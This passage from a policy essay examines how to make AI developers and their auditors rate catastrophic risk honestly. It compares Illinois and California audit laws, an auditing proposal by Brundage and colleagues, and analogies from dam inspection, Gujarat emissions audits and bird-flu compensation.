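### Applying the experiment to AI

The inspector in the dam example had a K of $1 million because a high rating might lose the inspector future business from the owner. Random assignment and a central pool would remove most of that cost. A government could use both for AI auditors, but repeat checks are harder to apply to them.

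In Gujarat, a second team could repeat a reading with the same standard instruments, and the legal limit was a number. An AI model's score depends heavily on how well testers elicit its abilities, so if a second team gets a higher score, the first auditor may have been careless or the second team may just have had better tools. The second team would also need the developer to give it access to the model. Because only a few companies are leading developers, an auditor might go easy on one in the hope of getting a job or consulting contract there later.

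A stored copy of an AI model is easier to recheck than a plant's emissions, because the copy does not change and emissions vary from day to day. A second team could test the same copy months later with better methods, if the developer had to keep it and give the team access. Auditors could also keep some of their tests secret, so that the developer could not train the model to pass them. Similarly, plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming but not when the colleges would check.

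### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

Illinois has the only American AI law that requires independent audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

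These rules stop a developer from paying extra for a good report, but not from replacing a strict auditor the next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the client still has a reason to be lenient. The Illinois law does not provide for auditors assigned and paid by the state, but the state could fund them with a charge like the one it already imposes on large developers to cover the cost of administering the law.

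The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include following its own safety framework. The law does not require the auditor to repeat the developer's tests or judge its thresholds. If, under a framework, a model reaches a level when the company determines that it has, an auditor could confirm that the company followed its procedure without finding out whether the rating was right.

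The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, but may restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version, which would make it hard for officials to check the auditor's work.

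In May 2026, the leader of the Illinois senate's Republicans said that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from doing these audits. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that amendments then clarified who could do the work, but that TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments.

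California's and New York's laws on the most powerful models require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but don't require independent audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. In September 2026, California's governor signed Senate Bill 813, which lets independent organizations assess whether AI systems comply with state law, CIO Dive reports. The California State Senate describes the scheme as voluntary, so a developer that takes part will presumably choose and pay the assessor.

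The other bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. It became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). According to the California State Assembly's summary, the 2025 version covered audits that another state law already required. A registry can keep out unqualified auditors, but a developer free to choose any listed auditor can still look for the most lenient one.

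Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models used only internally, and would choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's. Standard contracts would make it harder to shop for a favorable auditor, and people moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before starting their new jobs. A separate body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

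Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, and at the highest an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two are not yet feasible. The group also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Some members of the group work for organizations that assess AI companies, so they may have an interest in the growth of auditing.

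| Scheme | Is the audit compulsory? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Yes | The researchers, at random | A central pool |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Yes | The developer | The developer |
| California's Senate Bill 813, from 2027 | No | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer |
| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | They recommend it for leading developers | Open, with standard contracts to limit shopping | Open, with a call for alternatives to payment by the developer |

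Neither state has adopted the two changes that most directly reduced Gujarat auditors' dependence on the plants, random assignment and payment from a pool.

### Checking ratings against outcomes

A rater has more to lose from rating a hazard too low if later events will reveal the error. Bank supervisors, for example, can count the days when a bank's trading losses exceed its model's estimate, and raise the bank's capital multiplier within a year. Nobody can check estimates of rare catastrophes this way, because too few occur.

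Suppose a company reports that its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, when its own evidence supports 1 in 100. The chance of ten years passing without a catastrophe is 90% if the true risk is 1 in 100 and 99% if it is 1 in 1,000, so an outsider could learn very little from ten such years about which figure was right. At 1 in 100, it would take about 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe. If one did happen, the company could say it had been unlucky, and it might not have enough money left to pay for the damage.

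Smaller predictions are easier to check. A developer could state in advance how well a model will do when another team retests it, or how many hours outsiders will need to get past its filters. A few months might be enough to prove such a prediction wrong. But a developer can be good at predicting test scores and still misjudge the chance of a disaster, because a disaster also depends on what attackers do and how well other defenses work.

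### Penalties and protection for staff

The Illinois General Assembly also forbade materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $3 million fine is less than 0.6% of annual revenue for the companies that must have audits, so one fine adds little to H.

The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This protects honest mistakes, but it may also protect a company whose staff have talked themselves into believing a low estimate.

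Heavier penalties for hiding worrying results could lead companies to test less, because a company can avoid the risk of a large fine by not running the test. Governments that fear travel bans can likewise search less for new variants. Penalties for false statements therefore work better alongside a duty to run particular tests and keep the results.

Employees may know which tests a company avoided and which results it set aside. Illinois bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for safety risks who tell the authorities about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting system, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those the report accuses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts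 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these protections as stronger than California's and says New York's law has none.

The Hamaoka case suggests that an outside channel matters more than an internal one, since managers dismissed employees' complaints and the regulator acted after an outside tip. Protecting staff who report problems can help reveal evidence that their company hid, but staff can't report a danger that nobody looked for, and they may share their colleagues' bias.

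### Smaller steps between levels

A rater has less reason to avoid the next level up if its obligations cost less. Suppose a government adds a middle level to the dam scale, at which the owner must spend $10 million on monitoring and partly lower the reservoir. These precautions prevent half the harm from a failure. The full repairs still cost $100 million, and a failure with no precautions still costs the owner $500 million.

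Without the middle level, the owner declares the dam unsafe when the chance of failure is above 20%. With it, the owner chooses the middle level when the chance is between 4% and 36%, and declares the dam unsafe only above that. The public is better protected between 4% and 20%, because the owner would otherwise have done nothing. But between 20% and 36%, the owner now only monitors the dam instead of repairing it.

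A middle level therefore works best when most cases are only moderately dangerous, or when someone else can make the rater use the top level if the evidence warrants it. It also adds a second threshold for people to argue about.

### Compensation for reporting

Governments often compensate farmers whose animals they kill to stop a disease. Without compensation, a farmer who suspects bird flu in a flock of hens worth $100,000 has no financial reason to report it. Officials would kill the whole flock, so reporting would cost $100,000, and waiting would cost the same if the disease is real and kills every hen.

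Suppose the government pays 80% of the value of healthy birds that it kills, and nothing for birds that have already died. Reporting costs the farmer $20,000, while waiting still costs $100,000 if the disease is real. The farmer gains from reporting when the chance of disease is above 20%. If the government also paid 80% for dead birds, waiting would never cost more than reporting, so the farmer would have no financial incentive to report.

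Britain's bird flu scheme follows this logic. The government pays for healthy birds that it kills, but not for sick or dead ones. It doesn't cover the income that farmers lose while their sheds are empty, so reporting is still costly. The scheme is a useful example of how to design such payments, but its existence doesn't show that farmers report sooner because of it. That effect is hard to measure because an outbreak that a farmer hides leaves no record.

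The amount of compensation also matters, because a farmer who received 110% of a flock's value would gain from an infection and have less reason to prevent one.

A fund could compensate countries in the same way. In the earlier outbreak example, a fund that covered $150 million of the loss from bans would lower the government's line from 40% to 10%, the same reduction as the mild alert achieved. Rich countries would probably have to pay for it, but they would also gain from earlier warnings.

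Compensation suits AI developers less well. Officials can look up the price of a hen, but a company could easily exaggerate how much it would have earned from a model it held back. Generous payments would also reward companies for building models too dangerous to release.

### Rules that bind competitors

Part of the cost of a high rating comes from competition. Suppose a delay costs a developer $100 million, of which $70 million is business lost to rivals with similar models. If the same rule delays those rivals when their models become as dangerous, the developer may lose only about $30 million. With an H of $500 million, its line falls from 20% to 6%, and taxpayers pay nothing.

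A rule that applies to every company also needs to set the same threshold for all of them. The Illinois law requires every large developer to have a safety framework but lets each one define its own thresholds. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore rate them differently, and the stricter company would still lose customers to the other. A shared threshold would fix this, but it would also give the whole industry a reason to lobby for a high one. A state or national rule also may not bind foreign competitors.

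### Fixed formulas

Another approach is to give the rater fewer choices. The Torino scale's formula works well because several centers calculate the inputs from shared observations. A formula gives less protection if the rater controls the inputs, as banks did with value at risk (VaR).

Illinois uses a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations to decide which AI models its law covers, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ calculations for the original training and 3 × 10²⁵ for later stages is over the threshold, although neither amount would exceed it alone. This prevents developers from avoiding the law by splitting training into stages, but other ways of avoiding it may still be possible. For example, developers sometimes use one model to write training material for another, and the definition does not mention the computing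 this takes.

A formula also keeps the mistakes in its design, such as relying on computing power to measure danger, until somebody changes it. Leaving room for judgment would help with unexpected cases but would restore some of the discretion that the formula removed.

### The higher level unless the rater can rule it out

A policy can instead require the higher level whenever the rater can't rule it out, roughly as Anthropic's old policy did for Claude Opus 4. This leaves K and H unchanged, but the rater can no longer benefit from doubt alone.

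Requiring safeguards for every model that tests can't clear leads to more false alarms. Suppose that one of 20 models is dangerous, and that tests can clear only 12 of the 19 safe ones. The developer then has to protect eight models, seven of them unnecessarily. If the safeguards cost $100 million per model, the seven false alarms cost $700 million. That may be small compared with the cost of a catastrophe, but the developer pays for the false alarms while other people receive most of the benefit.

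People may then disagree about what "rule out" means. One person may accept a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, while another insists on less than 1%. A rule could state the figure, but staff would still have to estimate the chance, and their estimate could be optimistic. The company can also remove a threshold when it is struggling to rule out that a model has crossed it, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated research.

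A duty of this kind therefore also needs a safeguard against developers lowering ratings by rewording their frameworks. Illinois requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could also require the developer to rate its recent models under both versions, as the Federal Reserve did with banks. Readers could then see whether a change had lowered any ratings, though they would still have to decide whether the change was justified.

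### Separating the rating from the obligation

If a rating triggers no duty, the rater has less reason to distort it. Anthropic partly took this approach in version 3.0 of its policy. However, somebody still has to decide whether to act, and that person, rather than the rater, faces the burden of acting.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that honest ratings may have little effect on behavior when their consequences are weak, since honest audits changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

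Formally separating ratings from obligations may also fail to make the rater feel free of pressure, because other people can still respond to a rating however they like. WHO staff feared such responses when they hesitated to declare Ebola an emergency.

One compromise is to make the rating trigger a decision instead of a particular action. A developer that assigned the higher level might have 30 days to restrict the model or publish its reasons for not doing so, and a regulator could overrule its decision. The rater would face less pressure than under an automatic pause, and the developer could not quietly ignore the rating. But a developer that expected the regulator to order a pause would still have some reason to keep the rating low.

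### Comparing and combining the measures

The figures below give a rough comparison based on the dam example, assuming that the owner can afford any fine and that courts would prove dishonesty in half of the cases where a dam failed after a dishonestly low rating.

| Measure | Chance of failure above which repairs happen | Main price or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | The public bears most of the risk |
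| $1 billion fine for a dishonest low rating | 10% | Courts must prove what the owner knew |
| Government pays 80% of the repairs | 4% | Taxpayers pay $80 million per dam |
| Both the fine and the payment | 2% | Both of the above |
| No duty to repair attached to the rating | 20%, though the rating may be honest | Honest warnings may change nothing |
| State-assigned inspector whose rating binds the owner | 1%, if the inspector is accurate | Needs inspectors, access and repeat checks |

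The fine alone halves the owner's line and the payment alone cuts it to a fifth, so together they cut it to a tenth. Two moderate reforms can therefore lower the line as much as one extreme reform, such as paying 90% of the repair bill or raising H tenfold.

Other measures work only in combination. An independent inspector can't rate a dam without access to it, and requiring the owner to grant access does little if the owner can pick a lenient inspector. For AI, audits by people whom the developer does not choose would be much more valuable if the auditors could run their own tests on stored copies of the models and employees could safely tell them where to look.
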